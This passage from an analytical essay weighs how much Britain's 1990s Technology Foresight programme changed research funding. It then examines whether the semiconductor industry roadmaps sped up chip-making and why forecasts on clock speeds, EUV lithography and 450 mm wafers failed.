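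This deadline left little time for the Delphi survey, even though every panel had to take part in it. The second-round results arrived after the panels had chosen their priorities. The health panel wrote its Delphi statements in one afternoon and relied mainly on a separate survey of its own. The financial services panel spent four or five meetings on its statements and used the results extensively, but its members would have preferred something simpler. Thousands of people answered the questionnaires, but *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), found that the panels made little use of their answers, so Britain's priorities came mostly from the panels themselves.

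The panels made about 360 recommendations. A steering group then drew up 27 broader priorities, such as catalysis, materials and communicating with machines. Officials had wanted it to pick a few "super-priorities" that were specific enough to act on, but its members replied that they did not know enough to compare sectors. Georghiou and Keenan thought the 27 areas were so broad that they covered much of the research already going on. The health panel had deliberately left out important fields that it expected to receive support anyway, so its list showed where it saw gaps rather than what mattered most.

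### How much money moved?

The clearest case of new funding was the Foresight Challenge, a competition for joint projects between researchers and companies. More than 500 groups applied and 24 won, sharing £30 million of public money and adding £64 million from private partners. POST puts the public money at £40 million, probably because it included a further £10 million for Foresight awards under LINK, an older scheme for joint research. A minister listed that £10 million separately in Hansard (1998).

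The competition directed £30 million from the Department of Trade and Industry to projects that matched the priorities, but the department may not have been spending more on technology than before. POST reports that some people contrasted the fund with much larger recent cuts to the department's technology budget.

The minister also said that "well over £350 million" of public and private money had gone to research reflecting Foresight priorities since 1995. The items he listed add up to about £270 million, including £160 million for 19 new LINK programs. LINK would presumably have started some new programs without Foresight, so this figure is an upper limit on Foresight's effect.

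The largest official claim was that 54% of research council spending in 1997 was "aligned" with Foresight priorities. This means little without a 1994 figure to compare it with. If half of the councils' research already fitted such broad priorities before the panels met, the councils could have reported 54% after changing almost nothing. Georghiou and Keenan write that many people believed the councils had relabelled projects that would have gone ahead regardless. The councils had a reason to do so, since the office that ran Foresight also oversaw their budgets.

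Some of the alignment was probably more than relabelling. The government had reorganised the councils in 1993 and given them chief executives from industry, and most councils had set up committees of research users to help choose priorities. Georghiou and Keenan argue that these people saw Foresight as a useful source of ideas. But the reorganisation would have moved the councils towards industry's needs even without the panels, so it is hard to prove that Foresight steered them. POST concluded that the changes in council priorities "would probably have happened anyway" and that Foresight had made a difference only at the margins.

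The best evidence that the lists mattered comes from nanotechnology, which they left out. POST found that this omission appeared to be "a fatal handicap" when researchers competed for support. If the priorities had been only labels, nanotechnologists could have found one that fitted their work. The steering may well have done harm in this case, because restricting funds to the published priorities kept the agenda as the panels had seen it in 1994.

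Other government departments responded much less. In late 1995 senior civil servants formed a Whitehall Foresight Group to coordinate the departments, but it had little effect and more or less ceased to exist after about a year. The new Labour government later revived it. Georghiou and Keenan think it was unrealistic to expect more, because departments tend to fund only research that serves their own policies.

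Foresight may have had a larger effect on science funding that had little to do with which priorities it chose. When the Labour government reviewed all public spending, science received a substantial increase, mainly for infrastructure. Georghiou and Keenan think it helped that scientists could tell the Treasury they had already set priorities and acted on them, though they admit this is difficult to prove.

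### Does the process matter more than the report?

Many supporters of foresight would say that budgets are the wrong place to look. They argue that the main benefit comes from bringing people together, whatever they write in their report. Jesús Rodríguez Cortezo and Ana Morato, who describe Spain's program in the same UNIDO collection, sum up the benefits as "the five Cs":

- communication between groups that seldom meet
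- concentration on the long term
- coordination of future research
- consensus about priorities
- commitment to act on the results

The last two could make a forecast self-fulfilling. Havas and colleagues write that participants can shape the future by aligning their expectations. Georghiou and Keenan's account of British industry shows signs of this. Large companies did not expect to learn anything new about their main technologies, but managers who wanted to invest in a field could point to the published consensus and warn that competitors might move first. Van Lente thought promises turn into requirements in this way.

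Most people who assessed the British program agreed that it had improved contacts between universities, companies and government. The Royal Society's *Technology Foresight* (1995) called this the program's major benefit, but it appeared only a few months after the panels reported, too early to know whether the contacts would last. Better networks had been one of the program's aims from the start, but officials emphasized them more once it was clear that the panels had not produced a usable ranking of technologies.

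When someone asked how to measure Foresight's effectiveness at a meeting of the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000), one reply was that it was wrong to expect to measure the outcome of "quality people doing quality work". But the claim about contacts is fairly easy to test. The organisers had a list of 10,000 experts and only about 300 panel members, so an evaluator could have compared panel members with similar people on the list who did not serve, and counted the new joint projects each group had started five years later. An evaluator could also have checked whether the hundreds of unsuccessful Foresight Challenge teams mostly kept working together, which would have shown whether the contacts themselves were valuable or the money was what mattered. To test for shared expectations, an evaluator would need to ask people about their plans before and after the exercise, then check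 what they funded.

Hardly any evidence of this kind exists. POST's review and Georghiou and Keenan's study both describe a single program without a comparison group. Georghiou and Keenan examined two of the 15 panels closely. They call their work the most extensive evaluation to date, though they did it "on a shoestring budget". Havas and colleagues could draw on only four evaluations, all of later programs, in Britain, Sweden, Malta and Hungary. In Sweden, nearly everyone enjoyed taking part, and many said they had met useful people. But Havas and colleagues found that very little was known about whether participants stayed in touch or adapted to one another's views. The survival of whole networks seemed to depend largely on funding after the exercise ended, which makes it harder to separate the value of the process from that of the money.

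### What the link to budgets added

For Germany, there is evidence only for the first of the four links, take-up, and it is weak. The ministry welcomed the survey and paid for another, which shows interest but not that the survey changed any decision. Readers probably learned more from the survey's findings on German strengths and priorities than from its forecast dates, which were very close to Japan's.

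The British program got further than the German one. Research councils and ministers clearly took up its priorities, and the Challenge moved a modest amount of money. The work changed in at least some cases, since the minister reported that the winning projects included businesses that had never collaborated with university scientists. There is no good evidence about outcomes in either country. POST found that Foresight's message was not reaching the boards of large British companies or smaller firms, although the government was relying on industry to turn the research into wealth.

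Britain dropped the compulsory Delphi from its second round, which began in 1999. In 2002 it moved to separate projects on narrower questions, often sponsored by a ministry. Havas and colleagues, drawing on an evaluation by PREST, report that the environment ministry used the flooding project heavily in its long-term strategy. The Treasury said the project had made an important contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood funding at the high level set two years earlier. No one has shown such a specific effect on a budget for the 27 priorities of 1995. The ministry had an immediate use for the forecast because it already had money for flood defenses and had to decide how much to spend.

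## How the semiconductor roadmaps set the pace of the chip industry

The American chip industry's first national roadmap, produced in 1992, was much more exact than Britain's 27 priorities of 1995, which were so broad that much existing research already fitted them. The roadmap specified how small the features on a chip should be at three-year intervals until 2007, and many of the people who wrote it worked for the companies that would have to make such chips. In the mid-1990s, new generations of manufacturing technology began to arrive every two years instead of every three. The roadmap probably contributed to this change, which would make it the clearest case so far of a shared forecast speeding up a technology. But two of the first three faster steps came earlier than the roadmap's latest edition at the time had predicted, and most of the fall in chip prices that followed had other causes.

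### An observation that became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, the head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on an integrated circuit and projected that it would double every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975. The economist Kenneth Flamm points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) that this forecast did not depend on any new manufacturing technology. Moore thought that factories could reach that number with features of the existing size by making much larger chips. Other people in the industry were making projections too, as Moore acknowledges in *Moore's Law at Forty* (2006).

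Moore revised the forecast in 1975. The number of components had grown about 65,000-fold in fifteen years, and he divided this growth into three factors. Smaller components accounted for a factor of 32, larger chips for 20, and what he called "cleverness" in design for about 100. He thought the cleverness was nearly used up and expected the number of components to double only every two years from then on. Memory chips improved faster. The capacity of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers, quadrupled about every three years, or doubled about every 18 months. The 18-month figure became the popular version of Moore's law.

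Physics did not require any of these rates. Mollick (2006) notes that Moore's law has become the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in technology, and finds this odd given its record. People changed the law at least twice to fit the chips, so the rough match between them is weak evidence that the law influenced the chips.

Lécuyer has better evidence in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, because he studied what Moore did with the law. At Fairchild and then at Intel, which he co-founded, Moore used it as a management tool to push for new products and manufacturing processes, and to sell chips. But Intel depended on other companies for materials and machines, so it could not keep to the schedule alone. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. Irei adds in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* that Carver Mead, who is usually credited with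 naming the law, had done much to spread it in the early 1970s.

### Government money and an industry document

Japan's success in memory chips turned this informal schedule into an official one. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chip makers threatened national security. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a new industry consortium. *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011) describes its stated purpose as regaining technological superiority and market dominance. SEMATECH admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away the Japanese firm NEC, which had a factory in the United States.

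Congress also set up a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988, with members from industry and government. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, gives an insiders' account of what followed; William Spencer ran SEMATECH from 1992. In April 1991 the committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 specialists together in North Carolina to find out whether American companies could make a memory chip holding a billion bits by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The specialists drew up a timetable for it, called MicroTech 2000. Companies generally agreed that the technology could move faster, but questioned whether this would be worth the money.

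The committee was about to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association to carry on the work. The association gave the job to a technology committee under Moore, who was by then chairman of Intel. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days and agreed on the first national roadmap. The industry wrote the roadmap and chose its targets, but the government had convened the earlier workshop, sent people to the Texas one and paid half the costs of SEMATECH, which helped to organise it. Roadmapping cost only about $1 million a year.

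The industry published further national editions in 1994 and 1997. Federal funding for SEMATECH ended by mutual agreement in 1996, and in 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The result was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ended with the 2015 edition. In 2001, 839 experts volunteered for its working groups. Just over half worked for chip makers, and most of the others came from suppliers or research organisations.

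The roadmap cannot explain the American recovery its sponsors wanted. By Irei's account, the United States had regained the largest share of the world market by the early 1990s, too soon for a document distributed in 1993 to have made much difference. Japan's share kept falling even after Japanese experts joined the ITRS. Irei concludes that the roadmaps helped companies make advanced chips but did not help them compete with others who had the same information. SEMATECH's contribution is also disputed. In *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*, McLellan (2017) reports on a talk by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the ITRS while directing technology strategy at Intel. McLellan writes that SEMATECH's members worried about helping their competitors, and that people saw the consortium as a way to get public money for work already planned.

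### Reading one row

Each edition of the roadmap consists largely of tables, with years across the top and technical requirements down the side. One row in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) gives the target size of a DRAM memory cell, the patch of silicon that stores one bit. Another gives the half-pitch, half the distance from one line on the chip to the next. The editors named each technology node, or generation of manufacturing, after its DRAM half-pitch, so the 130-nanometre node had a half-pitch of 130 nanometres.

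| Year of production | Half-pitch, nanometres | Cell area, square micrometres | Cell area in squares one half-pitch wide | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 0.135 | 8 | white |
| 2003 | 100 | 0.060 | 6 | yellow |
| 2010 | 45 | 0.0122 | 6 | yellow |
| 2013 | 32 | 0.0041 | 4 | red |
| 2016 | 22 | 0.0019 | 4 | red |

The colours show how close engineers were to a solution. White meant that companies could already meet the target and were improving the process, yellow that they knew how to meet it, and red that nobody knew how. Engineers called a stretch of red entries the "red brick wall". The column of squares gives the cell area divided by the square of the half-pitch. Thinner lines alone would have kept the cell at eight squares. To meet the targets, designers also had to fit it into six squares by 2003 and four by 2013, which helps to explain why the colour changes in those years.

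The experts set the targets by assuming that Moore's law would continue and working out what that would require, so the targets were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. In 1994 many specialists doubted that the pace could last another fifteen years, but they could not agree on how it would slow down, so the organisers kept the old trend. According to the ITRS, ambitious overall targets also helped offset the caution of the specialist groups.

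A maker of lithography machines, which print the pattern onto the silicon, would look first at the yellow entries. These machines take years to develop, and their makers could use the row to estimate when customers would need the next one. They could also use the roadmap to estimate what customers could pay. In 1992 the experts set a target of $3.90 for processing each square centimetre of silicon in 1995 and allotted 35% of processing costs to lithography, or about $1.37.

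A chip maker could use the same row to decide when to design its next memory and equip a factory for it. Irei explains that the organisers expected companies to pay for their own work on the two nearest generations, where they mostly understood the problems. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the work on the most distant generation, and everybody would share the cost of research on those in between.

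The red entries were therefore the most useful ones for research funders. Gargini told his audience that a new idea needs about ten years of research before manufacturers can take it up, and that money cannot shorten that time much, but "if you start early enough, time is free". For instance, the 2001 edition warned that low-power transistors would probably need a new insulating material by around 2005. McLellan reports that imec, a Belgian research centre that worked with Intel, had working transistors with such a material by 2007. This shows that the warning was sound, but it may not have been needed, because Intel would have known about the problem anyway.

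Nobody had to follow the roadmap. Irei points out that it came with no research budget and that no person or organisation was responsible for meeting its targets. But there is good evidence that people used it. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan and organised its programs under the same headings. The 1992 edition concluded that the industry was neglecting chip design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and Spencer and Seidel say this influenced SEMATECH's board to start work in those areas in 1993. They also say the government used the roadmap to help set priorities for its own chip research. They were describing their own work, but a board decision about particular fields is more specific evidence of influence than anything the British research councils reported.

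### Why no company could speed up alone

In the 1960s a large chip company did nearly everything itself. By the 1990s other companies supplied the machines and materials, some firms designed chips without making them, and others made chips designed elsewhere. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, explains that this made it hard to coordinate a new node, which needs new lithography machines, chemicals, etching equipment and measuring instruments from different suppliers at about the same time. Only the very largest companies tried to coordinate all this themselves, which was expensive and gave competitors many of the benefits.

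Suppose five suppliers each provide one essential part of a new node, and production can begin only when the slowest has finished. If they all expect the others to take three years, a supplier that finishes in two spends extra money and then waits a year for its first sale. If they all expect two years, a supplier that takes three will hold up its customers and may lose them to a rival. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling, as long as two years is technically possible and the customers will pay for the extra effort.

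The chip suppliers could settle on either of two dates and find that it was correct, whereas in the earlier example of a device that arrives in 3 + 0.5*f* years, only a forecast of six years could be exactly right. An announcement can therefore move the suppliers from the slower date to the faster one for good, without anybody believing something false, as long as it convinces each supplier that the others will act on it. A document that all the main companies helped write is well suited to this, particularly if it also shows which part is likely to be late.

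The suppliers have to agree on the technology as well as the date. Gargini argued that usually only one of the competing approaches to a manufacturing problem can win, because the entire industry needs to adopt the same one. The roadmap's organisers were careful not to choose the winner themselves, so they listed possible solutions as examples and said that listing one was not an endorsement.

Before 1992, companies had used Moore's law as their shared schedule. Flamm thinks they kept to it because they expected their competitors to, even though a slower schedule might have been more profitable for all. This pressure mainly discourages slowing down, because a chip maker that does so gains no advantage if the others slow down too and may lose its market if they don't. Companies that wanted a slower pace would have had to agree on one, and competition authorities might well have objected. American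 law gave registered research consortia only limited protection from antitrust rules, and Flamm warned that governments might one day have to decide where cooperation on the roadmap became collusion.

### From three years to two

After Spencer took over in 1992, SEMATECH adopted a plan to shorten the interval between nodes from three years to two. Flamm (2009) argues in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that this effort succeeded and that the roadmap was a crucial part of it. The table compares two sets of published dates with the years the ITRS later recorded for each node.

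| Feature size, nanometres | MicroTech 2000, 1991 | National roadmap, 1994 | Actual year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 (120 in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The order of events supports Flamm, since SEMATECH set its goal several years before the nodes began to arrive sooner. He had helped shape government policy on SEMATECH as an official, so he was not a detached observer, but he is careful about the cause. He thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of the coordination from that of the announcement, which could have sped up the cycle by persuading suppliers that it was about to speed up.

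The published roadmaps fit the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast less well. The 1994 edition kept to three-year intervals between nodes, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year early. The 1997 edition scheduled the next node for 1999, and it arrived on time. The 1999 edition forecast a return to three-year intervals, which would have put the 130-nanometre node in 2002, but companies had it in production in 2001. Of these three nodes, only the 1999 one had a published two-year schedule, so only that forecast could have been self-fulfilling in the simple sense. SEMATECH's own plan or ordinary competition better explains the timing of the other two nodes.

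Companies had doubted that the 1991 timetable was worth the cost, yet from the 250-nanometre node onwards they were only a year behind it. The gap may have been even smaller, because the MicroTech planners were thinking of early production, while the ITRS counted a node only when factories were shipping in volume. If the companies were right about the economics in 1991, something had made faster progress more worthwhile by 1997. A roadmap could have done this by reducing duplicated research and the risk of being ready too soon, but so could the boom in personal computers or the growing competition from Korea and Taiwan.

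### What the price of chips shows

Flamm also tested the change in pace against prices, using a simple formula for the cost of one component:

cost per component = processing cost per unit of area × chip area ÷ components per chip

Under the old three-year cycle, the number of components on a chip quadrupled with each node. Each component took up half as much space as before, so the chip had to double in area. Processing a given area of silicon still cost about the same, so the cost of a component fell to 2/4, or half, in three years, which is a decline of 21% a year. DRAM designers built cells in three dimensions, so their chips grew to only 1.4 times their previous area. This cut the cost of a component to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its former level, a decline of 30% a year. DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, did fall by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995.

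If the same improvement takes two years instead of three, the annual fall should increase by about 11 percentage points, to 41%. The actual change was much larger. Between late 1995 and late 1998, DRAM prices fell by 64% a year, and Intel's processors became cheaper at a similar rate until 1999. Flamm concluded that a large part of this fall was temporary and that the decline would eventually settle at a little over 40% a year.

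Flamm later estimated that about half of the fall in the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors came from cheaper manufacturing. Perhaps a sixth to a third of that half came from the shorter interval between nodes, which would then account for 8% to 17% of the total fall. Flamm thinks this is somewhat too low, because it leaves out the gains in speed that smaller transistors can bring. He calls the role of the two-year cycle significant but not predominant. The estimate covers the shorter cycle whatever caused it, so the roadmap's own contribution may be smaller.

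### Demand, margins and Intel

Flamm's figures cover simple parts such as diodes as well as processors and memory, but he does not pursue the useful comparison between them.

| Annual change in quality-adjusted price | 1991 to 1995 | 1995 to 1999 | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% | −22 |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% | −46 |
| Thyristors and rectifiers | −1% | −13% | −12 |
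| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% | −13 |

A diode is one component, so manufacturers can't make it cheaper by fitting more components on a chip. But diode prices began to fall around the same time as the others. This suggests something besides the new nodes was lowering prices throughout the industry, perhaps by 12 or 13 points a year. It may have been weaker demand, stronger competition or both.

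Demand probably explains much of the change in DRAM prices. In the years before 1995, computer makers bought memory in unprecedented quantities, and prices hardly fell. Prices then dropped very quickly. From 1991 to 1999 they fell by an average of about 35% a year, only slightly more than the 30% Flamm's formula gives for the old three-year cycle.

The technical data on DRAM support the idea of a general speed-up even less. In slides from 2004, Flamm questioned his own account. He found that bits per unit of area grew by 42% a year from 1976 to 1994 but by only 37% from 1996 to 1999. The DRAM makers in his data still seemed to be on a three-year cycle. He warned that the data might leave out the most advanced manufacturers, which would matter a great deal because the ITRS dates refer only to the first companies to reach each node.

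Intel's desktop processors, by contrast, did fit a two-year cycle. Irei's dates support this, as the company went from 350-nanometre technology in March 1995 to 130-nanometre technology in July 2001, in three steps that averaged just over two years each. Intel may therefore have driven part of the acceleration. The company wanted to stay ahead of rival processor makers, and according to Lécuyer, Moore and his successors managed the roadmaps in a way that greatly strengthened its position.

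If Intel used the roadmap to compete, it is hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from competition and how much from the roadmap. Intel had a reason to hurry, but it needed its suppliers to hurry too, and the roadmap gave them evidence that there would be a market for their machines. Without the roadmap, Intel would presumably have pressed suppliers one at a time. That would have cost more and probably persuaded fewer of them, but a company of Intel's size could have achieved some of the acceleration.

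Lower profit margins are a weaker alternative explanation. If chip makers had accepted lower profits, prices could have fallen without any improvement in technology. Flamm cites some evidence that this happened in microprocessors. But for the American chip industry as a whole, he found that variable profit margins had apparently risen from about 40% in the late 1980s to 65% in the late 1990s, perhaps because companies had moved into more profitable products. Lower margins also do not explain why new nodes arrived sooner.

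Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, calls the roadmap one important element of a broader industrial arrangement, which seems about right. Moore's law had guided the industry for more than two decades before anyone wrote a national roadmap, and DRAM prices fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, faster than in the following decade. The industry would very probably have kept improving its chips quickly without the roadmap, but the roadmap could plausibly have made the cycle somewhat faster by giving hundreds of suppliers a reason to be ready at the same time.

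### A date to beat

Once the dates were public, companies had a reason to beat them. The 2001 ITRS acknowledges that chip makers often treated its figures as "targets that need to be achieved ahead of schedule" if they wanted to lead the industry. This competition soon made parts of each edition obsolete. In 1994 the experts expected 100-nanometre features in 2007 and 70-nanometre features in 2010. By 2001 they had brought these dates forward to 2003 and 2006.

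A simple example shows why such a forecast keeps missing. Suppose that companies always aim to beat the published date by a year, but that nobody can build the new node in less than two years. If the roadmap gives four years, the node arrives in three. If the next edition gives three years, it arrives in two. Only a forecast of two years, the shortest time technically possible, comes exactly true. Publishing any longer forecast leads companies to beat it, which would suit its sponsors, since they wanted the technology as soon as possible.

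The experts kept expecting the pace to slow. In the 1999 and 2001 editions, they forecast a return to three-year intervals for later nodes, but in 2001 the editors were already considering whether to bring the DRAM dates forward by another year. In 2009, Flamm found that calls for a slower cycle had mostly gone unanswered.

The faster schedule also brought the unsolved problems closer. In the 1999 edition, the experts had warned that a "red brick wall" at 100 nanometres could stop further shrinking by 2005. Two years later, they thought companies might reach it as early as 2003. Gargini said that a new idea needs ten years of research before manufacturers can use it. If so, each year companies gained on the schedule left researchers one year less to solve the problems.

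## Chip forecasts that failed and the end of the international roadmap

Chip makers beat many of the roadmap's dates for smaller features, but several of its other forecasts failed badly. Processors never came near the speeds in the 2001 tables, a new kind of lithography arrived fourteen years late, and the industry gave up on larger wafers after its three biggest companies had agreed on a date for them. A warning that chips might stop shrinking by 2005 also proved wrong, as the people who gave it had hoped. The international roadmap ended in 2016. The industry had changed so much by then that we can learn little from the closure about whether the roadmap mattered in the 1990s.

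| Forecast | Edition | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors running at 28.8 GHz | 2001 | 2016 | about 4 GHz in 2016 |
| Chips could stop shrinking at 100 nanometres | 1999 | 2005 | they kept shrinking |
| A new lithography in volume production | mid-1990s | 2005 | 2019 |
| Factories using 450 mm wafers | 2001 | 2013 | abandoned by the end of 2016 |

### Clock speeds and heat

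A processor's clock sets how many steps the processor takes each second. The 2001 ITRS forecast very fast clocks, along with a falling supply voltage and a moderate rise in the power a desktop chip could use.

| Year | Clock, GHz | Supply voltage, volts | Maximum power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 130 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 160 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 190 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 218 |
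| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 288 |

The experts had already allowed for some slowing. Slides by Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap's design chapter, show that clock speeds had been doubling every two years. The new forecast was that they would double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that.

The forecast depended on a falling voltage because the heat from a switching circuit is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. Between 2001 and 2016, the clock was supposed to become 17 times faster while the square of the voltage fell to 13% of its old value. The same circuit would then give off about 2.3 times as much heat, close to the increase in power that the experts allowed. At a constant voltage, it would give off 17 times as much.

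This calculation leaves out the growing number of transistors. Elsewhere in the same edition, the experts estimated that within 15 years high-performance processors would exceed the power limits of their packages 25-fold unless designers found ways to prevent it.

The supply voltage soon almost stopped falling. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off, so the 1999 ITRS had already noted that the switching threshold would have to stay roughly constant. In a talk from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Keast (2006) pointed out that lowering the supply voltage from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold, but that people expected the voltage only to halve over the next 15 years. Processor speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years, below 4 GHz.

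In 2003 the forecasters raised their figure for 2007 from 6.7 to 9.3 GHz. They did not add the power limit to their clock model until the 2007 edition, when the model started at 4.7 GHz and grew by about 8% a year. Intel had already changed course in 2004, when it cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processors working side by side. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors could just exceed 6 GHz in short bursts, still less than the 2001 forecast for 2007.

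In the roadmap's defence, its editors had warned readers not to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation". But a target helps only if somebody can meet it, and companies could not stop low-voltage transistors from leaking by agreeing on targets.

### The red brick wall

The most urgent of the problems with no known solution that made up the red brick wall of 1999 was the gate, the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off. A thin layer of silicon dioxide separates the gate from the silicon below. Engineers had made this layer thinner with each generation to keep control of the current, but electrons leak through a layer only a few atoms thick.

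The likely solution was an insulator with a higher dielectric constant. A layer with five times the constant of silicon dioxide can be five times as thick and give the gate the same control. But Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, reported that the industry had used silicon dioxide since the 1960s and that changes of this size normally took ten years or more. The experts called the gate the highest risk in this part of manufacturing and the time left "exceedingly short".

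Companies did get past the predicted wall. They stretched the silicon crystal so that current flowed through it more easily, and in 2007 Intel began selling processors with a new insulator and metal gates. The forecast looks self-defeating, as if the warning had prompted the work that proved it wrong.

The warning may not deserve much of the credit, because researchers had begun work on the new insulators in the mid-1990s, several years before the 1999 edition. It was probably more useful to universities and suppliers, which could not see inside Intel's laboratories, than to Intel. It was also useful for raising money. Kahng's slides also define a red brick as something that "REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment". Research budgets from before and after 1999 would help to show whether the red entries attracted more money.

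The warning was also more accurate than it first appears, and a better guide to the next few years than the table of clock speeds. Gargini told Burggraaf that it meant the end only of "the present scaling approach", not of the industry. According to Keast, the insulator stopped getting thinner in 2003, at 1.2 nanometres, which was why processor speeds had stalled. Chips continued to shrink, but shrinking no longer made them much faster.

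### Fourteen years late

Lithography machines shine light through a patterned mask, and finer patterns generally require a shorter wavelength. Diefendorff (2000), in *Extreme Lithography*, gives the usual formula:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process. The most advanced machines then planned for production used wavelengths of 193 and 157 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.4 nanometres, so a prototype with a numerical aperture of only 0.1 and a *k* of 0.52 could print 70-nanometre features.

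But air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each of the prototype's seven main mirrors reflected only about 70% of the light that reached it, which left 8% after all seven. A 1,700-watt laser produced about 10 watts of usable EUV light, of which 1 watt reached the mask. At that brightness a machine would process about ten wafers an hour, but factories needed around 80.

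The roadmap of the mid-1990s called for a new lithography by 2005, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). In 1997 Intel and other chip makers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid American government laboratories $250 million to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and aimed to have a machine in a factory by 2004. By 2000 the consortium expected production machines in late 2005, at about $15 million each. The 2001 ITRS forecast that EUV or a rival technique using electrons would arrive with the 45-nanometre generation, in 2010. A preproduction EUV machine cost $120 million in 2010. EUV entered volume production in 2019, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*.

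The light source caused much of the delay. Its problems pushed EUV back from one chip generation to the next, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*. The industry also needed EUV later than the experts had expected, because engineers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with the older machines. These methods were slow and expensive. ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all EUV machines, estimated that printing a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 steps with the older technology and nine with EUV. At a conference in 2005, one speaker predicted that nobody would ever "print a wafer for profit with EUV".

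The roadmap persuaded people that they needed a new lithography technology, but it was not the reason they chose EUV. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates. Intel backed it anyway and kept funding it through years of missed dates. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC committed about $6 billion to ASML in exchange for shares and further work on EUV. If experts in the mid-1990s had correctly forecast that EUV would arrive in 2019, companies might well have spent less on it and it could have arrived even later. The mistaken forecast may therefore have done some good, though it also drew suppliers into developing EUV machines, an effort that Canon and Nikon eventually abandoned.

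### Larger wafers that nobody wanted to pay for

Factories make chips on round silicon slices called wafers. A wafer 450 mm across has 2.25 times the area of the usual 300 mm one, so it holds more than twice as many chips, but many steps cost little more per wafer. In 2001 the experts expected the industry to need 450 mm wafers in 2013, though they were unsure whether anyone could grow suitable silicon crystals cheaply.

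The industry organised itself well for the change. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC (2008) announced that they were aiming for a pilot line in 2012. Three years later they founded the Global 450 Consortium in New York State with IBM and GlobalFoundries. *Semicon giants to develop next-gen tech in New York* (2011) put the companies' total investment at $4.4 billion, but this included a separate IBM project. Intel put funding for the consortium itself at $575 million or more. The consortium's briefing, G450C (2013), reported that suppliers were delivering more than 25 machines that year.

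By then TSMC had changed its mind. Shang-Yi Chiang, its former head of research, explains why in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). In his view, large companies promoted larger wafers mainly to drive out smaller competitors, since equipment makers would put their best technology into machines that only high-volume factories could afford. TSMC had gained from this when it competed with smaller firms, but in 2013 its only important rivals were Intel and Samsung, both bigger than TSMC.

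Chiang made the case to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, with a rough calculation. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers and Intel perhaps 8,000. If the new wafers took up 3,000 engineers at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left for everything else and Intel 5,000, so TSMC's available research staff would shrink from three-quarters the size of Intel's to three-fifths.

Three large American equipment suppliers told TSMC they opposed the move to 450 mm wafers. ASML said it would gain nothing from larger wafers, because its machines print a wafer one small area at a time. At a private meeting in San Francisco in July 2013, Chiang told Intel and Samsung that TSMC's priority was advanced technology. He recalls that Intel's representative walked out and that nobody talked about 450 mm afterwards.

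Chiang's account is one participant's memory, nine years later, of a decision he was proud of. Van Gerven's *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel* accepts it and connects the meeting with ASML's decision to stop developing 450 mm machines. But SemiWiki gives other reasons for Intel's own retreat in 2014, when its factories had spare capacity and a new one stood empty. The end was also less sudden than Chiang remembers. The consortium continued until the end of 2016. McGrath's *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (2017) quotes an analyst who thought the idea was "probably dead for another five to 10 years", and factories still use 300 mm wafers.

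### When a shared date helps

The 450 mm plan had a public date, agreement among the largest customers and a program to get suppliers ready together, which is nearly everything that should make a forecast fulfil itself. It failed because a shared date solves only the problem of companies waiting to invest until they know others will. The equipment makers and TSMC had good reasons not to invest even if everyone else did, because the equipment makers expected to bear much of the cost and TSMC expected to fall behind.

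EUV cost far more and took much longer, but Intel, Samsung and TSMC all wanted it, so they could withstand repeated delays. Money also helped because the obstacles were hard engineering problems that people could work on one by one. Replacing the gate insulator was similar, except that several promising alternatives already existed when the experts gave their warning. Companies also had the money and motive to raise clock speeds, but they could not solve the heat problem, so they pursued faster computers in another way.

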